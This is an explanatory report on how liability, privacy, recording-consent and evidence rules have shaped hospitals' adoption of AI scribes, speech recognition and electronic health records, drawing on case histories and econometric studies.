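# How liability and privacy rules affect the adoption of AI in clinical documentation

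## What is an AI scribe, and which rules apply to a clinical note?

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which is the signed record of the visit. Vendors also call it ambient AI or ambient documentation because it works from the conversation in the room, without dictation. Older speech recognition software only turns dictated speech into text, so the clinician still has to compose the note. American hospitals went from typed dictation to speech recognition and then, in the last few years, to AI scribes. Each new tool had to fit within existing law on who may hear what a patient says, who is responsible for the record and who can demand to see it. The evidence is patchy on whether that law slowed the change, helped it along or made little difference.

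*AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, a small experiment, compared four older and newer documentation workflows on simulated visits. In the first, the physician dictated and a secretary typed. In the second, the physician dictated to speech recognition software and immediately corrected its errors. The third, a newer variant, passed the dictation to a language model, which arranged it into a structured note. In the fourth, a smartphone recorded the whole consultation and software drafted the note from the recording. Only the fourth is an AI scribe, and only the fourth records the patient. In the other three, the microphone picks up a doctor talking about a patient, usually after the visit, so laws on recording conversations were barely relevant.

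### From microphone to signed note

*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of an AI scribe at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio between June 2024 and February 2025. Before recording any visits, the hospital signed a contract on patient data with the vendor, Abridge, and completed a cybersecurity review. Clinicians took an hour of online training. At the visit, the parent or caregiver consented aloud and the child assented. The clinician then recorded the conversation on a personal smartphone, which sent the encrypted audio to cloud servers in the United States and kept no copy.

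On those servers, speech recognition produced a transcript and a language model turned it into a draft note. The clinician opened the draft in Abridge's web portal, alongside the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records. The clinician edited the draft, which they could check against the transcript, then moved it into the EHR and signed it. Sign-off is the review and signature that make a draft the official note and the clinician answerable for it. Records and billing staff audited notes occasionally, as they had before the pilot.

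An AI scribe turns speech into a draft note in several stages, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains why their order matters. The phone measures the microphone's signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Speech recognition finds the words that best fit both the sound and the usual patterns of language. Other software separates the speakers and labels each as clinician, patient or someone else. A language model then predicts the note piece by piece from the transcript and instructions about format. Each stage works only from the output of the one before. If the software assigns a doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the language model receives a complaint that nobody made, and the draft will read as smoothly as a correct one.

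An AI scribe can't capture anything that nobody says aloud. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, said in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* that she now has to speak her examination findings, such as the absence of an abnormal sound in the neck artery, so that they reach the note. A scribe can also record talk that doesn't belong in the note. UTHealth Houston's compliance guide for clinicians, *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, gives the example of a parent who mentions being exhausted with the kids lately and whose note then records fatigue and stress at home as a symptom.

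Sign-off is meant to catch such errors of omission and fabrication. UTHealth Houston tells clinicians to review the whole note, correct it and attest that it reflects the visit. The EHR then locks the note and keeps an audit trail. But according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026), there is no established standard for recording how a note was produced in an audit trail, so whether anyone can later tell the software's words from the clinician's will depend on the hospital and the vendor.

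### Care, billing and evidence

Three groups read a clinical note for different reasons, and each has brought its own rules. Clinicians read it to treat the patient. The federal regulation *42 CFR 482.24* requires hospitals to keep a record that supports the diagnosis and describes the patient's progress. Every entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for the care must authenticate it.

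Insurers read the clinical note to decide what to pay. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for visits by code, and the record has to support the code. For most visits, the level of payment depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the clinician spent. *Evaluation & Management Services*, guidance from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, puts the improper payment rate for such visits at 10.3% in the 2024 reporting period, or a projected $3.9 billion. Wrong codes accounted for about half of that and insufficient documentation for about a third. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to want fuller notes, whether or not those notes benefit patients. CMS also warns that the volume of documentation should not be the main factor in the level billed. This warning matters more when software can produce long notes with almost no effort.

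Medicare treats notes transcribed by software much like notes written by a human scribe. CGS Administrators (2012), a contractor that processes Medicare claims, told clinicians that a human scribe need not sign a note, because the treating clinician's signature affirms that it adequately documents the care. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a CMS fact sheet dated July 2025 requires the clinician to sign records transcribed by another party, including artificial intelligence and dictation software. Clinicians may correct a note later, but CGS Administrators (2025) reminded them that any amendment must show its date and author.

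Courts read clinical notes to find out what happened. They ordinarily exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for records, including diagnoses, made in the course of a regular activity, at or near the time, by someone with knowledge or from information that person supplied. It makes another for what patients say about their symptoms and history for the purpose of treatment. A note can therefore put both the doctor's judgment and the patient's account in front of a jury years later. With an AI scribe, a recording and a transcript may also exist, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) points out that a party to a malpractice case could ask for them.

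### Privacy law and recording law

HIPAA, a US federal law, and its rules govern the privacy and security of health information held by providers, insurers and their contractors. A hospital may share patient information with a contractor only after the contractor has given written assurances about how it will handle the information, in a document called a business associate agreement. According to *Business Associates*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), the agreement must set out the permitted uses, prohibit others except where the law requires them, and require the contractor to use appropriate safeguards. The contractor is also directly answerable to the government and can face civil and in some cases criminal penalties for unauthorized use, according to HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions*.

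These rules fit AI scribes fairly well, though they were not written with AI in mind. HHS guidance from 2002 and 2003 gives an independent medical transcriptionist as an example of a business associate. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, by the law scholars Gerke and Simon (2025), concludes that the vendor of an AI scribe is likely one too. The paper also identifies a gap in HIPAA, which stops applying once a hospital removes the details that identify a patient, even though others can sometimes re-identify such data and a voice is hard to disguise.

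HIPAA mostly governs what hospitals and vendors do with information once they have it. Wiretapping and eavesdropping law determines whether they may make the recording at all. Under the federal one-party consent rule, recording is lawful if one participant agrees, unless the purpose is a crime or a civil wrong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*. Since the clinician takes part in the conversation, the clinician's own agreement is normally enough. But the exception for unlawful purposes can apply even when patients have agreed to be recorded. Gerke and Simon cite the conviction of a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing recording for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment.

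Some states go further and require all-party consent, which means everyone in a private conversation must agree before anyone records it. Under California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024), a first offense carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, up to a year in jail, or both. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) advises clinics to ask for consent at every visit, include any relatives in the room, write the answer in the chart, and stop recording if anyone changes their mind. Consent can be spoken, but posting a sign on the wall is not enough. Lawyers disagree on how many states require all-party consent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* counts 11 as of 2026, while the law firm McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* puts the number at more than a dozen.

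Eavesdropping law matters here because medicine's own doctrine of informed consent may not apply to AI scribes. That doctrine covers the risks of treatments and procedures, and Gerke and Simon doubt that note-taking software counts as either. A patient in a one-party state may therefore have no clear legal right to be told about the AI scribe, even if good practice suggests telling them.

### Who answers for a wrong note

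Malpractice occurs when a clinician harms a patient by failing to meet the accepted standard of care. According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, a patient who sues must establish that the clinician owed a duty and breached it, that the patient suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury.

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the AI scribe leaves it out, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague who relies on it prescribes penicillin. The duty of care is easy to show because the doctor was treating the patient. The doctor breached that duty if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the omission before signing. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the error and that it was foreseeable. If the colleague had also seen the allergy on a separate list and prescribed anyway, it is harder to show that the note caused the harm. If the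 patient has no reaction, there is no damage and therefore no case. The patient has the burden of proof, and in the United States, lay jurors commonly decide between experts hired by the two sides, as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes.

The patient may also be able to sue the doctor's employer or the manufacturer of the AI scribe. Under vicarious liability (*respondeat superior*), an employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work, so the patient can sue the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. A product liability claim against the manufacturer requires the patient to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult when the vendor sells the output as a draft for a professional to correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* assigns liability to the developer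 when a tool works on its own and to the clinician when it merely assists. An AI scribe counts as assisting when a clinician signs off on its notes.

No regulator checks AI scribes before they are used. Gerke, Simon and Roman (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, note that current AI transcription tools are not regulated medical devices, which leaves their safety to hospitals, clinicians and vendors. Those parties can agree by contract that one will cover another's losses, but such contracts are confidential. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, worry that clinicians will end up being blamed for errors they had little control over.

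### What counts as adoption

Diffusion, the spread of a technology, can mean that a hospital has bought an AI scribe, that a clinician has access to one, or that the clinician regularly uses it. Published figures mix these three measures. The estimate in KFF Health News that a third of providers have access includes everyone with a license, many of whom may never open the software.

The measures of adoption gave very different results at Akron. The hospital had bought the product, so on the first measure adoption was complete. It offered licenses to 65 clinicians in the first month, and 47 of them, or 72%, took one up. Over the whole pilot, clinicians who had adopted the AI scribe used it for 69.5% of their visits. The two rates come from overlapping but different groups. If both held for the same clinicians, a hospital reporting universal access would have an AI-drafted note for about half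 its visits. Studies elsewhere also measure adoption in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. Kuhn's review lists one in which use rose from 15% to 50% of physicians, another in which physicians used the tool in 9,629 of 17,428 visits, and a third with 1,809 adopters among 8,581 clinicians.

The distinction between buying an AI scribe and using it also matters legally, because some rules apply at purchase and others at each use. A hospital negotiates a business associate agreement once, before it starts using the scribe. In a state where everyone in a conversation must agree to its being recorded, consent comes up at every visit, so the requirement could limit use without affecting purchases.

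### Three hypotheses

The rules may delay adoption because legal review takes time, asking permission interrupts the visit, and fear of a lawsuit makes hospitals and doctors wait. If so, AI scribes should spread more slowly in all-party states than in otherwise similar one-party states, and lawsuits over recordings, several of which are now under way, should make buyers hesitate. Clinicians' comments from Akron slightly support this hypothesis, since some complained about privacy and the logistics of consent, but only 8 of the 47 comments were negative.

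Another hypothesis is that liability and privacy rules barely constrain adoption compared with cost, workload and software integration. The clinicians who accepted a license at Akron had more clinic days and finished fewer of their notes on the same day than those who declined. The hospital also expanded the program in stages, partly to contain its cost. Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that health systems are relaxing their return-on-investment calculations because replacing doctors is expensive. This evidence is suggestive, but all the Akron clinicians worked under the same hospital policy, so the study could not detect an effect of different rules.

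The remaining hypothesis is that clear rules speed adoption by settling who is responsible. A hospital lawyer has much less to work out when there is already a standard contract for transcription vendors and a Medicare rule on signatures. If the hypothesis is right, adoption should pick up after regulators issue guidance, and uncertainty should deter buyers more than strict rules do. But as Lawton and colleagues point out, a rule that places responsibility on whoever signs may reassure the hospital that buys the software and put off the doctor who is supposed to use it.

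## Why did speech recognition take decades to become routine in hospitals?

Speech recognition set hospitals and doctors at odds in this way long before AI scribes existed. Before speech recognition, a transcriptionist typed up the doctor's recorded dictation for the doctor to sign. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, began trying to replace transcriptionists with software in 1981. By 2022 the technology was "nearly universally accepted" in their field, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*. Most other specialties adopted it more slowly.

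### Four decades of adoption

Early speech recognition software was harder to use than a keyboard. Leeming, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *Computerized radiologic reporting with voice data-entry*, found that entering an accurate report by voice took significantly longer than typing it, and that users had to speak carefully and patiently to keep errors down. The software that Robbins, Horowitz and colleagues (1987) used in *Speech-controlled generation of radiology reports* could hold only 1,000 words, and a 900-word list covered about half of their reports. Users also had to pause between words.

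Few hospitals wanted the early speech recognition products. Kurzweil Applied Intelligence had sold one to radiologists since 1986 and dominated the market, yet it lost $738,000 on revenue of $2.2 million in one quarter of 1996, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Speech recognition companies hope radiologists embrace new products*. Most of its radiology sales went to military and veterans' hospitals. A court had convicted its former president over millions of dollars in fake sales, and some in the industry blamed the scheme partly on the difficulty of finding real customers. An IBM manager said most radiologists refused to dictate word by word with any company's software and were waiting for a product that could follow normal speech. IBM released one in September 1996.

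Sales then picked up. One vendor's president recalled that perhaps 10 to 15 American sites were using speech recognition around 1997. By 2001 about 300 used it routinely, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Speech systems earn respect as technology boosts productivity* (2001).

Speech recognition took longer to spread across whole hospitals. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Veterans Health Administration's Acquisition of Medical Transcription Services* (2006) counted 52 veterans' facilities using it, all on a limited basis, and 79 that did not use it, 48 of which had no plans to. KLAS's *Speech Recognition Market Growth Attributed to Benefits of Adoption, Including Meaningful Use* (2011), a release from a health technology research firm, reported that fewer than one in four hospitals used it. Westerlind (2019) reported from an industry survey that, by early 2019, at least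 80% of radiologists used speech recognition, about half of clinicians used it with their EHR, and only around 30% of pathologists and cardiologists used it at all. These figures count different things (sites, hospitals and individual doctors), so they don't form a single growth curve, but the gap between radiology and other specialties is large.

### Why radiology went first

Peter Haug, who helped run medical computing at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, called radiology reports the "low-hanging fruit" of speech recognition. *Voice recognition software getting better*, an article from around 1998, reports that each radiologist there read aloud to the computer for 40 to 60 minutes so that it could adapt to their voice, and was then dissatisfied for about three weeks. After that, a report was usually ready within 20 minutes of the X-ray, and radiologists were completing 42% of X-ray reports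 by voice. Haug expected more trouble in departments where clinicians move from patient to patient. The software also lacked the broad vocabulary that internal medicine and nursing need.

Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the software of that time already had a well-developed cardiology dictionary, and most cardiologists still weren't using it two decades later. Radiologists were also under unusual pressure to be fast. Once scans became digital, doctors across the hospital could see the images immediately and had to wait only for the report. *Radiology reporting* describes how turnaround time became a measure of a department's performance, often regardless of the quality of its reports.

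Speech recognition helped most by shortening the wait for reports. *Benchmarking Clinical Speech Recognition and Information Extraction* cites a study of more than forty American radiology practices in which reports took 16 hours with the software and 48 without it. Another study found that surgical pathology reports took 72 hours with it and 96 without. The two studies are not directly comparable, but a pathology department that cut its waiting time by a quarter had less reason to put up with the software than a radiology department that cut it by two-thirds. AuntMinnie's *Vocal Discord* notes that faster reports also let hospitals bill sooner.

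### Who corrects the software's draft

Hospitals could use speech recognition in two ways. In back-end speech recognition, the software drafts text from the doctor's dictation, a transcriptionist corrects it against the recording, and the doctor reviews and signs it. In front-end speech recognition, the words appear on the doctor's screen and the doctor corrects them without a transcriptionist.

With back-end speech recognition, software drafted the report and a transcriptionist corrected it. Crane, Branstetter and colleagues found in *Introducing Speech Recognition Technology without Disrupting Radiologist Efficiency* that transcriptionists worked three times faster when proofreading a draft than when typing a report from scratch. Radiologists readily accepted the system because they received cleaner text and their own work hardly changed.

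The front-end version could eliminate the typist's wages. At Chestnut Hill Hospital in Philadelphia, radiologists gave up traditional transcription within a week of getting the software. The hospital recovered its costs in about a year and then saved about $100,000 annually. But David Weiss, who chaired the radiology department, told Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists were angry about having to do extra work to save the system money. "The controversy is, whose money is it saving?" he said. Applied Radiology's *Speech recognition* likewise describes the software as shifting at least some costs rather than saving them, because radiologists now spend time on editing and typing that transcriptionists used to do.

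Speech recognition also shifted responsibility for catching errors onto doctors. They were answerable for the reports they signed with or without transcriptionists, but now they had no second reader. Adam Flanders, a radiologist in Philadelphia, told RSNA that experienced transcriptionists used to spot errors and omissions and send reports back for correction. Without them, that work "fell fully to the radiologist."

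Many doctors resisted speech recognition. KLAS's *Benefits of front end speech software outweigh physician resistance* (2014) reported that almost half of the organizations interviewed named clinician adoption as their biggest challenge with front-end software, yet nine in ten of the hospitals planned to expand its use. Erik Ranschaert, a radiologist quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition*, worked at a Dutch hospital that already had the software in 2000. The hospital kept paying for transcription for almost another decade because its radiologists used the system as a digital recorder.

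### How many errors got through

Whether losing transcriptionists mattered depends on how many errors they were catching. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) measured this for back-end speech recognition in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two health systems, in Boston and Colorado. A trained student listened to each recording repeatedly and made a reference transcript. The team then compared this transcript with the note at three stages and counted every word added, dropped or changed. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note.

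| Stage of the note | Total errors | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's review | 461 | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the physician's sign-off | 328 | 0.3 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors. Physicians removed about 29% of those that remained, although they halved the number of clinically significant ones, from 41 to 21. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because the text they received was nearly clean and the remaining errors were presumably the hardest to see. But they also missed some obvious problems. Transcriptionists mark inaudible passages with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

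Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that a doctor using this software without a transcriptionist would have faced about 38 errors per note instead of two. The researchers did not test this setup, known as front-end speech recognition. The draft errors included "adequate" for "inadequate" and a patient's age recorded as 70 instead of 17.

du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015), in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports in a multilingual South African*, teaching hospital, did study reports that radiologists had corrected themselves. They compared 300 of these with 300 reports typed by the department's two transcriptionists. Errors remained in 25.6% of the speech recognition reports and 9.3% of the typed ones, and clinically significant errors in 9.6% and 2.3%. Four years later the rate for speech recognition was 24.3%, so practice had made little difference. The hospital had not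 updated the software in the meantime, which means the result doesn't show whether newer versions were better. Radiologists also chose which method to use for each report, and many spoke English as a second language.

Earlier radiology studies that du Toit and colleagues cite found errors in 4.8% to 35% of speech recognition reports. In one department with an error rate of 22%, most radiologists estimated their own rate at below 10%. Doctors who underestimate their errors by that much have little reason to slow down and proofread.

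Speech recognition in EHRs had to compete with the keyboard, because many doctors were by then typing their own notes. In an experiment reported in Hodgson's *Evaluating the use of speech recognition for electronic health record documentation* (2022), emergency doctors completed set tasks in a commercial EHR, either by speech or with a keyboard and mouse. Complex tasks took 18.4% longer by speech. Across all tasks, doctors made 138 errors other than typing slips when using speech, compared with 32 when using the keyboard. When the experiment was repeated, the counts were 137 and 26. ECRI, a patient safety organization, summarized the first experiment in *Has Speech Recognition Software Advanced Enough for Safe Use with the EHR* (2017), which gives the number of participants as 35. The group was small and the conditions were artificial, but the doctors who preferred typing evidently had good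 reason. *The digital scribe* suggests that these problems may have arisen partly because developers had "bolted on" speech recognition to record systems instead of designing the two together.

### A privacy threat and a fatal dose

Hospitals that kept their typists also faced legal risks. On October 7, 2003, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical center received an email from a typist in Pakistan, who threatened to post patients' records online unless she received money that a subcontractor allegedly owed her. She attached real dictation by UCSF doctors. UCSF had hired a California company, which passed the work to a transcriber in Florida, who passed it to one in Texas, who sent it to Pakistan. UCSF and the California company both said they had not known the work would go abroad. According to California Healthline's *Transcriber Threatened To Post Medical Information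 From University of California-San Francisco*, the debt was $500. The Florida transcriber agreed to pay part of it, and the typist withdrew the threat the next day. GAO's *Privacy* (2006), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the same episode without naming the hospital.

UCSF responded by revising its contracts to require transcription companies to give notice before subcontracting. Politicians also reacted, and by March 2004 California's legislature was considering at least three bills to ban or restrict sending medical information abroad, while five other states were considering limits (Chin, 2004, *California could ban foreign outsourcing of patient files*). HIPAA already required hospitals to have a business associate agreement with a transcription company, but GAO points out that it did not require them to monitor whether the company complied.

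The best evidence that privacy concerns encouraged speech recognition comes from the veterans' health system. In February 2005 a subcontractor in India, in a dispute over payment, threatened to expose the records of about 30,000 veterans. The VA Office of Inspector General concluded that there was no practical way to ensure that contractors protected patient information, and recommended using speech recognition to bring the work in-house. It also made a financial argument. The audit had begun with a complaint about overbilling, and the auditors estimated that the health system could have saved $6.2 million a year by paying its cheapest contract rate everywhere. The VA agreed to study speech recognition, a national transcription contract or a mix of the two. It had already added a ban on sending veterans' data abroad to its standard business associate agreement, which, as at UCSF, was quicker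 than changing how doctors worked.

In the Alabama case, a doctor at Thomas Hospital dictated a discharge summary in March 2008 for a 59-year-old woman who needed 8 units of insulin. Typists in India, working for subcontractors of the hospital's American vendor, mistakenly typed 80. According to Rubin, Russell and Cohn's *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (2013), the form with the correct dose was being scanned, so a nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an order form that already carried the doctor's signature. Staff at a rehabilitation facility gave the patient 80 units, and she died eight days later. In December 2012 a jury awarded her family $140 million against the hospital and the transcription companies. The Associated Press's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) also reported the judgment, which the hospital called excessive.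 Testimony indicated that outsourcing had saved the hospital two cents per line.

Colin Luke, a healthcare lawyer, wrote in *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (Birmingham Medical News, 2013) that the verdict might discourage offshore transcription. He thought it might also make hospitals wary of electronic transcription and automatic signatures, which would have hindered software adoption too. Luke expected an appeal, so the family may have received far less than the amount awarded. The family's lawyer said the hospital kept the same vendor for at least a couple of years after the death, which suggests that the death alone did not change what the hospital bought.

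There is little sign that the verdict changed what other hospitals bought either. *Front-End Speech 2014* (Stewart, 2014), based on interviews with 56 healthcare providers eighteen months after the verdict, lists the attractions of front-end software as lower transcription costs, shorter documentation times and fuller accounts of the patient, none of which concerns liability. The case also gave hospitals little reason to buy software that could itself mishear a number. Its clearest lesson was that nobody should act on a note before the doctor has read it, and a hospital could apply that without buying anything.

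### Was the law to blame for the delay?

The timing suggests that privacy law was not the main cause. Speech recognition made the least progress between 1981 and 1996, before HIPAA existed, and spread quickly in radiology once the software could follow normal speech. Federal privacy law also cannot explain why radiologists adopted it much faster than cardiologists, since the same rules covered both. Privacy was sometimes a practical obstacle, as at LDS Hospital, where staff worried about nurses speaking patient information aloud on the wards. But a hospital that ran the software on its own computers exposed its records to fewer outsiders than one that used a typing service.

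Cost is also a weak explanation after the mid-1990s. IBM's 1996 software cost about $4,500 and needed a computer costing at least $3,500 to $4,500, while transcription cost $12,000 to $15,000 a year for each radiologist, by IBM's figures. The time doctors spent editing fits the evidence better, because it explains why hospitals were keen on the software but doctors were not, and why so many hospitals that had bought it struggled to get doctors to use it. Accuracy matters partly because doctors have to find every error the software makes. In Westerlind's survey, people most often gave accuracy as their reason for not having adopted speech recognition.

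Fear of malpractice suits is harder to rule out as a cause. Doctors who complain about accuracy may be worried about the time it takes to fix errors, harm to the patient, or being sued over a mistake they missed, and surveys that offer "accuracy" as a single answer can't separate these concerns. Evaluations of the technology don't help much either. Hodgson and Coiera (2015), in *Risks and benefits of speech recognition for clinical documentation*, reviewed 23 studies, most of them in radiology, and analyzed editing time, turnaround, errors and economic benefit, but not legal exposure. A useful test would compare purchases before and after the Alabama verdict, or between states where doctors face different risks of being sued. Without such a test, it is unclear how much fear of malpractice suits contributed to doctors' resistance.

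## Did privacy and evidence rules slow electronic health records?

For EHRs, Amalia Miller of the University of Virginia and Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared states in two studies. In one, they found that state restrictions on sharing patient data reduced hospitals' adoption of EHRs by roughly a quarter. In the other, they found that adoption was reduced by roughly a third when state courts made electronic records easier for a patient's lawyers to obtain.

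### Privacy laws and the value of sharing records

In theory, a privacy law could speed or slow the adoption of electronic health records (EHRs). Patients who trust the law to protect their records may be happier to have them on a computer, which would encourage hospitals to buy EHRs. But an EHR is more useful when nearby hospitals also have one, because an emergency doctor can then look up the allergies of a patient who usually goes elsewhere. A law that makes sharing difficult removes some of this benefit, but not the benefits within a single hospital, such as less paperwork for nurses and better use of medicines.

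*Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2008) used data on software purchases at 2,910 hospitals. By 2005, 41% of hospitals had installed a basic EHR or were installing one. Miller and Tucker grouped states by whether a statute barred hospitals from disclosing patient information to outsiders without the patient's authorization. About half the states had such a statute by 2002.

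Hospitals in states with a privacy law were slightly more likely to have an EHR, even after Miller and Tucker adjusted for factors such as hospital size, payroll and local income. But this comparison could hide a deterrent effect, because a state with wealthy, well-organized patients might both pass privacy laws and have hospitals that buy a lot of software.

Miller and Tucker used instrumental variables to get around this. An instrument is something that makes a privacy law more or less likely but has no other connection with what hospitals buy. They chose two signs of how much a state's residents care about privacy. One was the share who had signed up to the national Do Not Call list to avoid telemarketers. The other was the state's opposition to Real ID, a federal law that sets identity checks for driver's licenses and that critics saw as a step towards a national identity card. They then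 estimated the effect of privacy laws using only the differences in state privacy laws that these two measures predict. The estimate changed sign, and a privacy law now appeared to cut EHR adoption by 24%, according to the abstract of their 2008 draft, or 27%, according to its main text.

Miller and Tucker looked for the reason in how hospitals respond to their neighbors. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption of an EHR made another hospital in the same area about 7% more likely to adopt, but they found no such effect in states with a law. Because neighboring hospitals may buy the same software just because they are alike, Miller and Tucker again used instruments, in this case features of the neighbors that affected only the neighbors' own ability to adopt. One was belonging to a chain spread over several regions, since those chains often had old computers that were hard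 to connect to an EHR.

Privacy laws also seem to have affected which EHR systems hospitals bought. Miller and Tucker (2016), in *Frontiers of Health Policy*, reported that hospitals in states with privacy laws were twice as likely to choose systems that didn't connect easily with other hospitals' systems. This fits their explanation, because a hospital that can't share records has little reason to pay for compatibility.

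As a check, Miller and Tucker repeated the main analysis on software that monitors vital signs in intensive care and warns staff when a patient is deteriorating. Hospitals rarely store this data or send it to anyone else, so a disclosure law shouldn't affect whether they buy the software. Miller and Tucker found no statistically significant effect.

### Can the 24% be trusted?

The instruments are the weakest part of the privacy study. Instruments that predict the laws poorly can produce badly biased estimates. Researchers usually measure this predictive strength with the F statistic and generally want at least 10. In the 2008 draft, the F statistic for the instruments together is 2.98, although Do Not Call sign-ups were a significant predictor on their own. The main estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, which means that if the laws had no effect, chance would produce a result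 at least this far from zero up to one time in ten.

The instruments also have to be related to EHR adoption only through the law. Miller and Tucker ran a standard test for this and found no sign of a problem, but the test assumes that at least one instrument is valid. In a state where residents object to telemarketers and identity cards, patients and doctors may also dislike electronic records, and that could keep hospitals on paper with or without the law.

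The intensive-care comparison is only weakly reassuring because the estimated effect on that software was also negative. It was about half the size of the effect on EHRs, but the estimate was so imprecise that the two true effects could be equal. Miller and Tucker acknowledged the imprecision.

The meaning of the 24% is a little unclear. The coefficient in the draft works out at a fall of about 24 percentage points, which is far more than a 24% fall when average adoption is 41%. INFORMS's *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), a press release from the publisher of *Management Science*, gives the published result as 11% per three-year period, or 24% overall. When Miller and Tucker looked back on the work in 2016, they described a different instrument, based on how closely divided state legislatures were, and reported similarly large effects. Similar results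 from a second instrument support the finding, but they don't settle how large the effect was.

Some evidence for the finding doesn't rely on instrumental variables. States changed their privacy laws 19 times in the period Miller and Tucker studied, and 15 of those changes loosened them. Adoption rose by 21% around the time of the change in states that dropped some of their rules, compared with 11% in states that kept them (Silva 2009, *EMR adoption higher in states with fewer privacy rules*). This is a more natural comparison, but a state may loosen its privacy law as part of a wider campaign for electronic records, and the campaign could explain the larger rise.

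The study also treats very different laws as the same. Florida let a hospital's own staff and attending physicians see records without the patient's consent. New Hampshire required written consent for release to anyone the law didn't already authorize, and explicitly covered computerized records. The New Hampshire penalty was $50 per violation per day or the actual damages, whichever was greater. Miller and Tucker separated strict laws from weak ones and got results in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 24% is therefore an average over a mixed group of laws and a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. HIPAA's privacy rule also took effect nationally in 2003, so they measured the effect of state law on top of federal law.

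Privacy advocates raised other objections to the study. Deven McGraw of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, told Computerworld, in *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*, that Miller and Tucker had used old data and ignored funding and business value. Deborah Peel, a psychiatrist who chaired a patient privacy group, told Silva that the real obstacles were cost and badly designed systems. McGraw's criticism is only partly fair, since Miller and Tucker did adjust for size, payroll and ownership by a hospital chain. Peel may well be right that cost mattered more, but privacy laws could still have had an effect of their own. Cost is also part of Tucker's explanation, because hospitals had to pay for custom filters and access controls to comply with each state's law.

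### Electronic records as evidence

An EHR logs who opened or changed an entry and when. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, describe a lawsuit by a patient left quadriplegic by surgery. The patient's lawyers shifted their focus from the surgeon to the anesthesiologist after a time stamp in the electronic record cast doubt on whether the anesthesiologist had been present for the whole operation. In another case, an Arizona radiologist opened a patient's record to prepare for a deposition and accidentally created a time stamp that made it look as if someone had just modified the record.

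In electronic discovery, lawyers obtain the other side's electronic records before trial, including time stamps and edit histories. Before states had rules for this, the two sides often agreed to leave electronic material out because they didn't know how a court would handle it or whether it would be worth the expense. The new rules generally required each side to produce electronic records along with other documents. Industry specialists told Miller and Tucker that hiring the necessary computer experts raised the cost of assembling a malpractice defense by 50%.

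The effect of evidence rules on adoption was hard to predict, because a detailed record can also help a hospital show that it followed its own procedures. In a survey that Miller and Tucker cite, 6.1% of Massachusetts physicians with an electronic health record had a history of paid malpractice claims, compared with 10.8% of those without one. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for specialty, practice size and other characteristics.

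Miller and Tucker's November 2011 draft of a paper published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2014 covers 3,712 hospitals from 1994 to 2007. By 2007, 13 states had rules on electronic discovery. Miller and Tucker compared adoption within each state before and after its rule and adjusted for national trends, so permanent differences between states couldn't explain the result. In an average year, 3.3% of the hospitals that still lacked an EHR signed a contract for one. A discovery rule lowered this rate by 1.1 percentage points, or about one fewer contract a year for every 100 such hospitals.

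Miller and Tucker estimated that electronic discovery rules had more than twice as large an effect on adoption at hospitals with below-median admissions as at the rest, where the effect was not statistically significant. They suggest that small hospitals find it harder to pay for the lawyers and computer staff that electronic discovery requires. Their data left out many of the smallest independent hospitals, so they may have underestimated the average effect.

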